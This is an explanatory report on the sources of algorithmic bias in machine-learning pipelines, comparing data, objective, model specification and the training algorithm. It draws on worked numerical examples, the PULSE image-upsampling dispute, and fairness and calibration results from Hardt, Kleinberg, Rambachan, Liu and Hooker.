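# Where bias enters a machine-learning pipeline: data, objective and model versus the training algorithm

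## The parts of a training pipeline and the meanings of bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that the outputs of a computer system impose on a group of people. For example, software that guesses gender from photographs may fail far more often on Black women than on white men, and a lending model may reject reliable borrowers from one group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Many such systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Four things shape what the program does: the examples, the quantity it should predict (with a score for its mistakes), the form of the model, and the procedure that fits the model to the examples. Researchers disagree about which of these cause bias. A common position is that the fitting procedure contributes almost nothing, because the examples, the score and the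 form of the model already determine its result. Whether that is right depends partly on experimental results and partly on how "bias" and "algorithm" are defined, since each word has several meanings.

### From data to deployment

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which sorts harms by the stage at which they arise, follows a hypothetical lender from start to finish as it builds software to recommend whether to approve a loan. The lender's team first picks a population, perhaps everyone in the state or everyone who has applied before, and samples from it. For each person it records features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. It then prepares the data by filling in missing credit histories, grouping detailed occupations under broader headings and rescaling income to run from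 0 to 1. Out of 1,000 records, it might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test.

Next comes training. The introduction to *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton, Li and Smola, compares a model's parameters to knobs: each setting of the knobs gives a different mapping from inputs to outputs. Training usually starts from a random setting, takes some of the examples, turns the knobs a little so that the predictions on those examples improve, and repeats. The popular methods in deep learning are versions of gradient descent. At each step the method works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. (The loss is a number that scores how wrong the predictions are. For numerical predictions the usual choice is squared error, the square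 of the difference between the prediction and the true value.)

The trained loan model outputs a score between 0 and 1, not a decision. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which the system recommends approval, design the screen the loan officer sees, and use the system on applicants who may not resemble the original sample.

Zhang and colleagues list four components of nearly any machine-learning problem: data, a model, an objective function, and an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. This report defines them slightly more narrowly, to compare them as sources of bias. The data are the training examples with their recorded values. The objective consists of the chosen target, which is the quantity the model should predict, and the loss function that scores predictions. The model specification covers the input features, the architecture (the form of the computation from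 inputs to output) and any limit on how intricate a pattern the model can represent, known as its capacity. The training algorithm is the procedure that searches for the parameters, including the starting point, the update rule or optimiser, the order of the examples and the stopping time.

In real projects, several items could belong to more than one part of the pipeline. The prediction target is one example. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the team predicts a measurable proxy, such as repayment of an earlier loan. Choosing that proxy is a decision about the objective, but if a clerk records a repaid loan as a default, the error is in the data. Data preparation also spans more than one part. Filling in a missing credit history changes the data, while grouping occupations changes the input features and so counts as model specification. Adding nine copies of every record from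 a small group changes the data, and multiplying that group's loss by ten changes the objective, but the same model minimises the average loss in both cases, so the distinction here is only a matter of classification.

Regularisation is harder to classify. Engineers usually add it to the loss formula as a penalty on large parameters, but it belongs to the model specification because its purpose is to limit capacity. Stopping training early can have much the same effect, but it belongs to the training algorithm. When a team trains several candidates and keeps the best, the choice belongs to whichever part differs between them. Choosing between architectures is part of the model specification, and choosing between update rules is part of the training algorithm. A model whose starting parameters come from earlier training on other data has been through two pipelines, each with its own four parts.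 The approval threshold, the loan officer's screen and the use of the system on new people come after training and lie outside all four parts. Bias can arise there too, even when nothing is wrong with the training pipeline.

### A model with a single parameter

A small example shows how the parts fit together. Of the training examples, 90% come from group A and have the true value 0, and the other 10% come from group B and have the true value 10. The model takes no inputs and outputs one number, c, for everybody. The objective is average squared error, and the training algorithm is gradient descent.

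The squared error is c² on each example from A and (c − 10)² on each example from B. Averaged over all the examples, the loss is

L(c) = 0.9c² + 0.1(c − 10)²

and its slope is

L′(c) = 1.8c + 0.2(c − 10) = 2c − 2.

The slope is negative when c is below 1 and positive when c is above 1, so the loss has a single lowest point, at c = 1. Gradient descent moves c against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, each update replaces c by c − 0.1(2c − 2), which shortens the distance to 1 by a fifth. Starting from 0, c moves to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, and after twenty steps it is about 0.99. Starting from 10, c falls to 8.2, then 6.76, and continues towards 1.

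At c = 1 the squared error is 1 for group A and 81 for group B. The average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, so group B, a tenth of the examples, accounts for nine-tenths of the remaining loss. Training stops there because the effects of a small increase in c on the two groups cancel. The increase would reduce the loss on each B example nine times as much as it would raise the loss on each A example (the slopes are 18 and 2), but there are nine times as many A examples.

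This setup has all four parts. The data contain the 90–10 mix. The objective is squared error, with every example counting equally. The model specification allows only one prediction for everybody and includes no input that distinguishes group A from group B. The training algorithm has a starting point, a step size and a stopping time. An experimenter can change any one of these parts and leave the rest alone, which is the cleanest way to find out where group B's error of 81 comes from.

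### What people mean by "bias"

Whether that model is biased depends on what "biased" means, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, to the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles about bias. They found 18 topics and widely varying definitions. Some of the articles treat bias as a statistical parameter for the designer to tune, with no suggestion that it harms anyone.

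The sense of bias that matters to the people affected is a moral one. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) begin with the everyday meaning, "slant", and narrow it to technology that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. In this sense, a systematic error is a bias only if it comes with an unfair outcome, and an unfair outcome that happens once, by accident, is not a bias. The word "bias" without an adjective is best kept for this meaning.

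Statisticians use "bias" in a sense that has no moral content. Estimator bias is a gap between an estimate from a sample and the true figure for the whole population. The philosopher Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a sample with an average height of 210 cm from a population that averages 170 cm. Textbooks are usually stricter and count only the gap that remains on average over many repeated samples, so a gap in one sample is not enough. A common cause is selection bias, which is sampling that gives some people a better chance of inclusion than others. Stinson imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs too high for short people to reach.

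Estimator bias can be zero even when a model unfairly disadvantages one group. If the 90–10 split in the small example matches the population, then c = 1 is the population's mean and the estimator bias is zero, but Group B still gets a squared error of 81.

Inductive bias is a preference for some patterns over others, which a learning system needs in order to predict cases outside its training data. Suppose a loan decision depends on three yes-or-no facts about the applicant, which allow eight combinations, and the training data give the right decision for six of them. Four possible rules agree with all six. For either of the unseen combinations, two of those rules lead to approval and two to refusal, so the data support no prediction without some reason to prefer one rule. Dietterich and Kong made the general point in 1995 that all the possible functions, taken together, predict that "every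 possible future outcome has equal likelihood" (quoted by Jarrahi and colleagues). Much inductive bias comes from the model specification; a model that can output only one number is an extreme case. When it comes from the training algorithm, researchers call it the implicit bias of training. Such a preference is not unfair in itself, but it may suit one group much better than another.

Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 taxonomy, as summarised by Friedman and colleagues, also sorts bias in the moral sense by its origin. Preexisting bias enters the system from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias arises from the design. For instance, punch-card voting systems with long written instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots more often. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when students whose culture values cooperation use educational software built around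 competitive games.

One case of bias can have several origins. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road and reported them to the system that allocated repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods reported more bumps because they had more smartphones. That could be preexisting bias (unequal wealth), technical bias (the app needed a particular kind of phone) or emergent bias (the users differed from those the designers expected), and Stinson finds it hard to say which. Dividing bias by parts of the pipeline has the same difficulty, since the parts also interact. But it has one practical advantage, which is that an engineer can replace a loss function and retrain the model, whereas nobody can change how wealth was distributed in a city's past.

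### Measuring a disparity between groups

A group disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's error rates, scores or decisions. Two criteria are common for yes-or-no decisions. In a lending example, Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval) and G is the group. Demographic parity holds when Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G), the approval rate, is the same for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, which holds when Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G, Y) is the same for every group at each value of Y. Groups then have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay (the true positive rate) and among those who would not (the false positive rate).

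Imagine 100 applicants from group P, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 from group Q, of whom 20 would repay. Two lending rules treat them as follows.

| Rule and group | Approvals among those who would repay | Approvals among those who would default | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, group P | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| Rule 1, group Q | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 50% |
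| Rule 2, group P | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| Rule 2, group Q | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% |

Rule 1 satisfies demographic parity by judging group P with some care and approving applicants from group Q at random. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will, when the lender has little or no training data on one group. They also object that demographic parity can forbid a perfect rule, one that approves exactly the people who would repay. Here the perfect rule would approve 50 applicants from P and 20 from Q, which violates demographic parity. Equalised odds always permits the perfect rule. Rule 2 satisfies equalised odds but has unequal approval rates. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only that the true positive rates match, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever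 their group.

None of these measures can show where a disparity came from, because they depend only on the decisions, the outcomes and the group labels. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and proved that different patterns of dependence among features, group and outcome can give identical results on all such measures.

The measures can also miss a disparity. The model in the small example outputs 1 for everybody. A constant output cannot vary with the group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, yet group B's squared error is 81 times group A's. For a model that predicts a quantity, the average error within each group is more informative.

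### What people mean by "algorithm"

"Algorithm" is almost as ambiguous. In the narrowest sense, it means a piece of mathematics or logic, and calling that biased makes no more sense than calling a sum biased. In the broadest sense, it means a whole decision system in its social setting. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in 2019, has the word in its title, but its text covers automated decision systems such as face recognition in police work, and nobody doubts that those can be biased. Stinson chooses a meaning between the two, following ordinary usage in computer science, where an algorithm is a finite set of well-defined rules for a specific task. She thinks people talk past one another partly because some use the word more broadly than others, and she opens with the 2020 dispute over PULSE, an image-sharpening tool that turned a blurred image of Barack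 Obama into a white man.

The task makes the difference in Stinson's best example, which involves no machine learning. School boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to virtual classrooms for the 2020–21 school year. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet were left without them. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The first letter of a surname is therefore a rough proxy for race.

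Alphabetical order did no harm in another case she describes. She once supervised an exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. The hall had the same desks, paper and lighting as the others, so the sorting put nobody at a disadvantage. The same rule was discriminatory when used to ration teachers. Correcting the data would not have helped the Toronto pupils, because their names were already accurate.

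The shortage of teachers meant that some pupils had to wait, but alphabetical order determined which ones.

Stinson uses such cases to separate where a bias lies from who, if anyone, is responsible for it. In Toronto the bias was in the rule as the boards applied it. She considers it a grey area whether the boards should have foreseen the result. She borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Stinson finds clear negligence in a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a classifier to detect "criminality" in photographs of faces, because the history of such attempts and the skew in who gets convicted were well known. People can produce a faulty dataset without behaving badly, or an unfair model despite good intentions.

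Stinson lists five stages at which bias can enter: problem selection, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. She counts algorithm design and model building as "algorithms themselves", and concludes that algorithms themselves can be biased. Her cases are persuasive, but they show bias in the objective and the model specification rather than in the training algorithm. YouTube's recommendation system, her example of biased design, was optimised for watch time and clicks instead of user satisfaction, which is a choice of objective. Her example of biased model building is the system that assigned British A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled the exams. It tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results that a pupil at a school with no earlier A* could not get one. This limit on what the model could output is part of the model specification.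 Stinson does name the optimiser among the choices that can favour a majority, but someone could accept both cases and still hold that the training algorithm, in the narrow sense of the procedure that searches for parameters, is not a source of bias.

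## The argument that the training algorithm only carries out its instructions

### The dispute over PULSE

A version of that position drew wide public attention in June 2020, during the dispute over PULSE, an image-sharpening tool. A programmer had posted a demonstration that anyone could run, and a Twitter user produced the white Obama within a day or so. Other users found more cases. VentureBeat reported at the time that PULSE gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man.

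Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on 21 June, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The network inside PULSE was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of photographs mostly of white people. LeCun wrote that if exactly the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias", and referred him to a tutorial in which she had argued that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics. Andrey Kurenkov collected these posts and dozens of replies in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), published in the online magazine The Gradient.

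Several replies pointed to other parts of the pipeline. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, while absolute error might let more people look Black. He was right that the loss function affects who gets a good result, but his example is shaky because absolute error favours the median. In the one-parameter model with groups A and B, it would move the prediction from 1 to 0, further from the minority. Maxim Raginsky noted that researchers normally explain what a network learns by the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss, yet "somehow this perspective goes out the window when we talk about bias".

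LeCun clarified his position the next day in a thread of 17 posts. He said he had never written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, and he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. The list did not include the training algorithm. His claim was about PULSE, where "the bias clearly comes from the data". He also thought data had become the main cause in general, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves less room for a designer's prejudices.

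Whether he was right about PULSE depends on how the tool works, which *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes. The tool uses StyleGAN, an existing network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face, and is never trained to sharpen photographs itself. It starts from a random list and takes 100 steps of gradient descent to search for one whose face, once shrunk, matches the blurred input. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image, so the input doesn't fully determine what the person looks like, and the remaining details depend on StyleGAN's tendencies.

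After the dispute, Menon and colleagues updated their paper to investigate four possible sources of the bias. PULSE searches only the surface of a sphere, where StyleGAN's typical inputs lie, so they tried spheres of other sizes, with no apparent effect. They then checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 photographs per subgroup. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, and they judged this variation too small to be the main cause. They also tried many random starts, in case the search was missing suitable faces of people of colour that StyleGAN could produce, but this made no difference. That left StyleGAN itself, and they quote an outside analysis which found that 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black.

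This supports LeCun less directly than it might seem. The optimisation that Menon and colleagues ruled out as a source of the bias was the search PULSE runs on each photograph, not the training of StyleGAN. StyleGAN's data, objective, architecture and training algorithm could each have contributed. Menon and colleagues say that mode collapse, the tendency of networks of this type to leave out some of the variety in their training data, may have made the imbalance worse.

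Four years later, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, came close to running the Senegal experiment. They trained PULSE and four other methods on FairFace, about 87,000 photographs spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and again on a subset of about 20,000 that was more than 80% white. For one test, they made inputs with no information about race by averaging many faces and shrinking the result to 4 × 4 pixels. PULSE turned almost all of these into white faces after training on the mostly white set. After training on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, and a classifier labelled nearly all its outputs Southeast Asian or Latino.

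Their measure of unevenness runs from 0, when all seven categories are equally common, to 6, when every output falls into one category. Balanced data brought PULSE down from 5.67 to 2.43. The same change brought DDRM, a method based on a diffusion model, down from 5.20 to 0.08. So LeCun was right that the data mattered a great deal, but balanced data did not give PULSE balanced outputs, and the result varied widely between methods with the same data. The methods differ in architecture, objective and fitting procedure all at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the training algorithm. (The two datasets also differ in size, and the classifier is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace.)

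### The trainer and the screener

The fullest version of the argument predates the PULSE dispute. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) ask how a court could tell whether an employer's software discriminates. They first separate two algorithms that people often treat as one. The "screener" takes one applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction, such as future sales. The "trainer" takes records of past workers and produces the screener.

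Their trainer covers much more than a search for parameters. To build one, people decide which past workers to include, which outcome to predict and which characteristics to offer as candidate predictors. Prejudice can enter through any of these decisions. A fitting procedure then selects which predictors to use and sets the weight of each.

Kleinberg and colleagues think human judgement matters least at this last step, where many people expect a programmer's misjudgements to do the most damage. In their example, a police force wants to predict which recruits will perform well. If left-handed and right-handed officers did equally well in the past, the fitting procedure gives handedness no weight. If graduates did much better than non-graduates, it gives a degree some weight. Nobody sets these weights by hand, because they follow from the correlations in the records. For that reason they call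 training "in some sense the opposite of a black box". They argue that it summarises the data it receives, for the outcome someone chose, and that the screener it mechanically produces cannot add bias of its own.

Proponents of this argument compare the training algorithm with a human manager, who may discriminate without admitting it or even knowing it. The algorithm has no ulterior motives, which helps a court trying to establish intent. This is less help in finding the cause of a disparity, because a procedure without motives can still produce one. In Toronto, for example, alphabetical order left pupils with surnames at the end of the alphabet without teachers.

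Another passage in Kleinberg and colleagues seems to conflict with the idea that correlations settle everything. They point out that race, neighbourhood and high school are closely correlated in the United States, and that a procedure will keep whichever subset of such variables is most useful for prediction. Suppose neighbourhood and high school are equally useful in the training records. Their correlations with the outcome then give no reason to prefer one, but the choice could matter a lot to an applicant from a poor neighbourhood who attended a good school. Something else in the pipeline has to determine which variable is kept, and it could be the training algorithm.

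### Dividing a gap into parts

In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues set out to show that all the bias a designer adds comes from three human choices: the outcome, the input variables and the training procedure. An applicant's complete description is x, and the applicant's true productivity is f(x). The designer cannot observe f and instead uses a measure g(x), such as a supervisor's rating. The designer also has only a reduced record of each person, r(x), and would like to have some function h of that record. Training on a finite dataset yields t, an estimate of h.

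For any of these functions, let D be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Then

D(t ∘ r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h ∘ r) − D(g)] + [D(t ∘ r) − D(h ∘ r)]

where t ∘ r means that the designer applies t to the reduced record. Here is the formula with invented numbers for a firm that scores applicants out of 100, with men as the advantaged group.

| What the firm averages | Gap between men and women | Change from the row above | What Kleinberg and colleagues attribute it to |
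|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 4 | | Structural disadvantage |
| Supervisors' ratings, g | 9 | +5 | Choice of outcome |
| Ideal score from the reduced record, h ∘ r | 12 | +3 | Choice of input variables |
| The trained model's score, t ∘ r | 10 | −2 | Training procedure |

The final gap is 4 + 5 + 3 − 2 = 10. The sum would be correct with any other numbers too, because the formula adds and subtracts the same intermediate gaps. The formula only names whatever gap appears between h and t, and gives no reason to expect that gap to be small.

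The label "training procedure" does not refer specifically to the training algorithm, since Kleinberg and colleagues also use it for the choice of training data. One of their examples is a firm that deliberately hires weak minority candidates for a while, so that a model trained on its records will predict poor performance from minority applicants. The fault in that case is in the data, not the update rule.

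They also admit that designers could "under-optimize" by settling for a badly fitted screener that helps some groups and hurts others. They think this could happen by accident or on purpose, and expect that an outsider who retrains the model could catch it. So even under the fullest statement of the argument, the training algorithm can be a source of bias unless the optimisation is competent and done in good faith.

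Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give a shorter decomposition. They treat the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error, and divide the gap in average predictions into three differences between the groups:

gap in predictions = base-rate difference + measurement-error difference + estimation-error difference

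In the invented firm, the men have an average true productivity of 68 and the women 64. Supervisors rate the men accurately, at 68, but rate the women at 59. The model predicts 69 for the men and 59 for the women.

- The base-rate difference is 68 − 64 = 4.
- The measurement-error difference is 5, because supervisors underrate women by 5 points and men by none.
- The estimation-error difference is 1, because the model overshoots men's ratings by 1 point and women's by none.

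That gives 10 = 4 + 5 + 1. The final 1 combines the +3 from the input variables and the −2 from the training procedure in the table. If a different optimiser, with the same data, target and architecture, produced a gap of 13, the estimation-error difference would have to rise from 1 to 4, because the base rates and the ratings would be unchanged. An outsider who saw only the 4 could not tell whether it came from the optimiser, a small sample of women or a missing input.

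The model makes the same prediction for groups A and B, although their true values differ by 10 and the recorded values are accurate. The estimation-error difference is therefore −10. Gradient descent had found the exact minimum, but the model specification allowed only one prediction for everybody. The term "estimation error" can conceal this cause because it suggests too little data or careless fitting.

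Because the decomposition uses averages, it can also miss errors that cancel within a group. If the firm's model rated half of the women 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the average estimation error for women would be zero. The decomposition would therefore not detect an optimiser that made predictions for one group noisier without shifting their average.

Rambachan and colleagues use the decomposition to choose remedies. They recommend better training data and a better proxy for the outcome, and leave base-rate differences to policies outside the algorithm. They do not recommend a better optimiser, although the optimiser's effects are part of the total being decomposed. They also doubt the slogan "bias in, bias out", since in some settings a model trained on prejudiced people's decisions can favour the group those people disliked.

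### Why a concern for equity leaves training unchanged

The same four economists and computer scientists reached a stronger conclusion about training in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). They consider a benevolent planner who must allocate a limited number of opportunities, such as jobs or loans. She cares about the results the selected people achieve, and she may give more weight to results in a disadvantaged group. They ask whether she should train her model differently from someone who cares only about efficiency.

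They proved that her best policy is to predict each person's outcome as accurately as possible and admit everyone whose prediction exceeds a threshold for their group. If she counts each unit of output from the disadvantaged group as 1.25 units, a predicted output of 80 in that group is worth as much to her as 100 in the other. If the places run out at a value of 100, the threshold is 80 for the disadvantaged group and 100 for the other. Her concern for equity determines the thresholds but doesn't change the predictions.

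She also would not hide group membership from the model or discard data because prejudice had affected it. If she believes that supervisors rate women 5 points too low, she can train the model on the ratings and correct its predictions afterwards. Discarding the ratings makes sense only if she thinks they contain no information about productivity. Rambachan and colleagues extend the conclusion to a regulator of private firms, some of them prejudiced. If each firm discloses its data, training procedure and decision rule, the best regulation in their model does not restrict how firms train their algorithms.

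This is a good argument against one popular remedy, which is to force a fairness constraint into training and accept worse predictions. But it is weak evidence about the causes of bias, because the paper's assumptions rule out any effect of the training algorithm. The planner starts with prior beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, so a given dataset leads to exactly one set of predictions. When the paper introduces a learning algorithm, it assumes a consistent one, whose predictions approach the true averages as the data grow. Any two such algorithms therefore converge on the same predictions. The analysis leaves out the possibility that two optimisers trained on the same finite dataset might treat women differently.

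The result also assumes that people agree on which outcome matters, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge, and that the planner is free to set a different threshold for each group. Different thresholds do not fix a model that ranks people badly within a group. If a lender's model scores one group almost at random, lowering that group's threshold gives it more loans but does not help the lender identify who would repay.

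### What a low loss guarantees

A theorem about calibration in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) comes closer to limiting what a training algorithm can do. A lending score is calibrated for a group if, at every score, the share of people in the group who repay equals the score. For example, 70% of those with a score of 0.7 repay. The calibration gap is the average distance between the score and the repayment rate at that score.

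Let L(f) be the average loss of a score f over the whole population, and let L* be the loss of the best possible score, one that may use group membership as well as all the features. For squared error, the theorem gives

calibration gap ≤ 4√(L(f) − L*)

and, for one group that makes up a share p of the population,

calibration gap in the group ≤ 2√((L(f) − L*) / p).

The proof applies however f was produced, so if SGD and Adam both end within 0.0001 of the ideal loss L*, both models have an overall calibration gap of at most 0.04. This is the best support in the literature for the idea that the choice of optimiser is harmless, because an optimiser that made a model badly calibrated would also leave its loss noticeably above the ideal. In experiments on census income data and records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training gave scores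 close to calibrated for many different groupings, even when the model could not see the group.

The guarantee weakens for small groups. With the same excess loss of 0.0001, the limit on the calibration gap is about 0.02 for a group that makes up 90% of the population and 0.06 for one that makes up 10%. For one that makes up 0.1%, the limit is 0.63, which rules out very little.

It also depends on the loss being close to L*, and a training algorithm can work perfectly without achieving that. If the model with groups A and B is rescaled so that the true values are 0 and 1, training gives everybody a score of 0.1, with an average loss of 0.09. A model that could see the group would have a loss of 0, so the theorem allows a calibration gap of up to 1.2, which places no limit on scores between 0 and 1. The scores are in fact badly calibrated, since group B gets 0.1 when its true rate is 1. A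 large amount of data does not help here, and neither does a low loss on the training examples, since the theorem is about the loss on the population.

Even a perfectly calibrated score may be unfair by other standards. Liu and colleagues proved that when groups differ in how often they repay, a score close to the best possible must in general violate a version of equalised odds for scores, which requires groups to have equal average scores among people with the same true outcome. They conclude that anyone satisfied with calibration as a standard of fairness should also be comfortable with unconstrained machine learning, since it tends to produce calibrated scores. The theorem offers little reassurance to someone who rejects that standard.

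### The three premises

To conclude that the training algorithm adds nothing, one needs three premises:

1. Training reaches the lowest loss that the model can achieve.
2. Only one set of predictions achieves that loss.
3. The update rule minimises the stated objective, and not some altered version of it.

All three hold for the one-parameter model with groups A and B. Its loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere. Gradient descent with any fixed step size between 0 and 1 converges to c = 1 from any starting point. Newton's method, which subtracts the slope (2c − 2) divided by the curvature (2), reaches that value in one step, since c − (2c − 2)/2 = 1. Group B's squared error is 81 with either method. The argument is therefore correct in this case, and the cause of that error must lie in the data, the objective or the model specification.

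Linear and logistic regression usually behave the same way, as long as no input duplicates the information in the others. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people worry about machine learning in tasks where they accepted logistic regression for years. The researchers' impatience with this worry is fair for convex models. But the loss of a deep network is not convex, and such networks can often fit the same training data in many different ways.

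Even in the convex example, stopping gradient descent after three steps of size 0.1 is enough to violate a premise. A run that starts at 0 reaches c = 0.488, where the squared errors are 0.2 for group A and 90.5 for group B. A run that starts at 10 reaches c = 5.608, where they are 31.4 and 19.3. Which group has the larger error depends on the starting point, although the data, objective and model are identical.

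An update rule can also pull training towards a different minimum. Each example in group A contributes a slope of 2c, and each example in group B contributes 2(c − 10), which is about −18 near the minimum. Suppose the rule caps every example's contribution at 2 in either direction. Group A's contributions stay within the cap, while group B's shrink to −2. The average slope is then 0.9 × 2c − 0.1 × 2, which is zero at c = 0.11 instead of 1. Group B's squared error rises from 81 to about 98, and longer training would not reduce it. The procedure no longer minimises the loss, even though the formula for the loss is unchanged.

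Engineers have good reasons to use such a cap. Differentially private training, for example, caps each example's contribution and then adds random noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one person. A minority's examples are especially likely to be capped when they push the model strongly in the opposite direction from the majority's, as they do here.

### Hooker's reply

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, answered the data-only view the year after the PULSE dispute in a short essay, *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021). She calls the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset a "surprisingly sticky belief". Hooker thinks design choices such as the length of training and the use of differential privacy can change accuracy for under-represented groups. Both choices are part of the training algorithm, and they correspond to the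 two ways of breaking the A/B example.

She also gives two reasons why repairing the data is not enough. To resample or reweight a dataset, a team must know in advance which sensitive features cause the unwanted bias. It also needs complete labels for the protected attributes and every proxy for them. *Bias in the Machine*, a later article on AI ethics, adds that even if a team meets both conditions, its system may still act on proxies.

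These reasons concern how to reduce bias and don't establish what causes it. A bias could come entirely from the data and still be easier to reduce by changing the model or its training, so a change to training that reduces a disparity doesn't prove that training created it. But her reasons do count against the remedy LeCun proposed during the dispute, which was to equalise how often each category of example appears in training. That remedy requires someone to know the categories. FFHQ, the dataset behind the white Obama image, has no race labels, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues had to use a different collection of faces for their experiment.

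## How data produce biased outcomes

Suresh and Guttag use two examples to show that collecting more data corrects some biases but not others. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the training data include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more of their records, and the retrained model does better on women. In the second, her co-worker trains a model to predict who would make a suitable lab technician, using résumés and the ratings that people gave past candidates. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model doesn't change, because the problem is in the ratings and every new example comes with the same kind of rating.

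Both colleagues could say that their data were biased. Suresh and Guttag object to that phrase because it treats data as a fixed object and ignores the process that produced them. They list seven sources of harm instead, and three of these concern data:

- Historical bias comes from an unjust world that the data record accurately.
- Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people.
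- Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor or uneven measures of what matters.

Of the other four, aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones) comes from the model specification. Learning bias covers modelling choices that widen gaps between groups, so it can come from the objective, the model specification or the training algorithm. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative test data, and deployment bias from using a model outside its intended purpose. Data can also introduce bias when outcomes are known only for selected people, or when a model's own decisions affect the data.

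### An unjust world, accurately recorded

A dataset can be complete and free of errors and still produce a harmful model. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A program learns them from large collections of text, and "nurse" becomes closely associated with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's prejudices.

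More text of the same kind would only reproduce the pattern. Suresh and Guttag suggest that a team might instead deliberately over-sample or under-sample, so that the data no longer match the world. This introduces selection bias in the statistical sense to reduce bias in the moral sense. The team has to decide for itself what the data should look like, because choosing the data for accuracy would lead back to the original sample.

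In lending, too, if past discrimination left one group poorer, and poorer people default more often, an accurate model will reject applicants from that group more often. This is the base-rate difference in the decomposition by Rambachan and colleagues, and any competent training algorithm would learn it.

### Too few examples of a group

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a group can end up with too few examples. The team may sample the wrong population, such as by using data from Boston for a model that will serve Indianapolis. The group may be a small part of the right population, as pregnant people are among adults aged 18 to 40. Or the sampling may be uneven, as when hospitals hold test results only for patients who seemed seriously ill. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, was meant to cover all natural images, but about 45% of its pictures came from the United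 States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on it were much worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from Pakistan or India.

One harm of having few examples of a group is that estimates for that group are noisier. The typical error of a sample average is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the values and n is the number of examples. If the data contain 900 examples of one group and 100 of another, with the same spread in both, the typical error is three times as large for the smaller group.

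The second is competition between groups within a shared model, which persists no matter how much data the team collects. In the one-parameter model with groups A and B, the 90–10 mix gave a prediction of 1 and squared errors of 1 for A and 81 for B. With a 50–50 mix, the best single prediction is 5 and both groups have a squared error of 25, so balancing the data removes the disparity but makes group A's error 25 times as large. If the model had an input that identified the group, it could predict 0 for A and 10 for B with either mix, and balancing would change nothing. The effect of an unbalanced dataset therefore depends partly on the model specification.

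### *Gender Shades* and later audits

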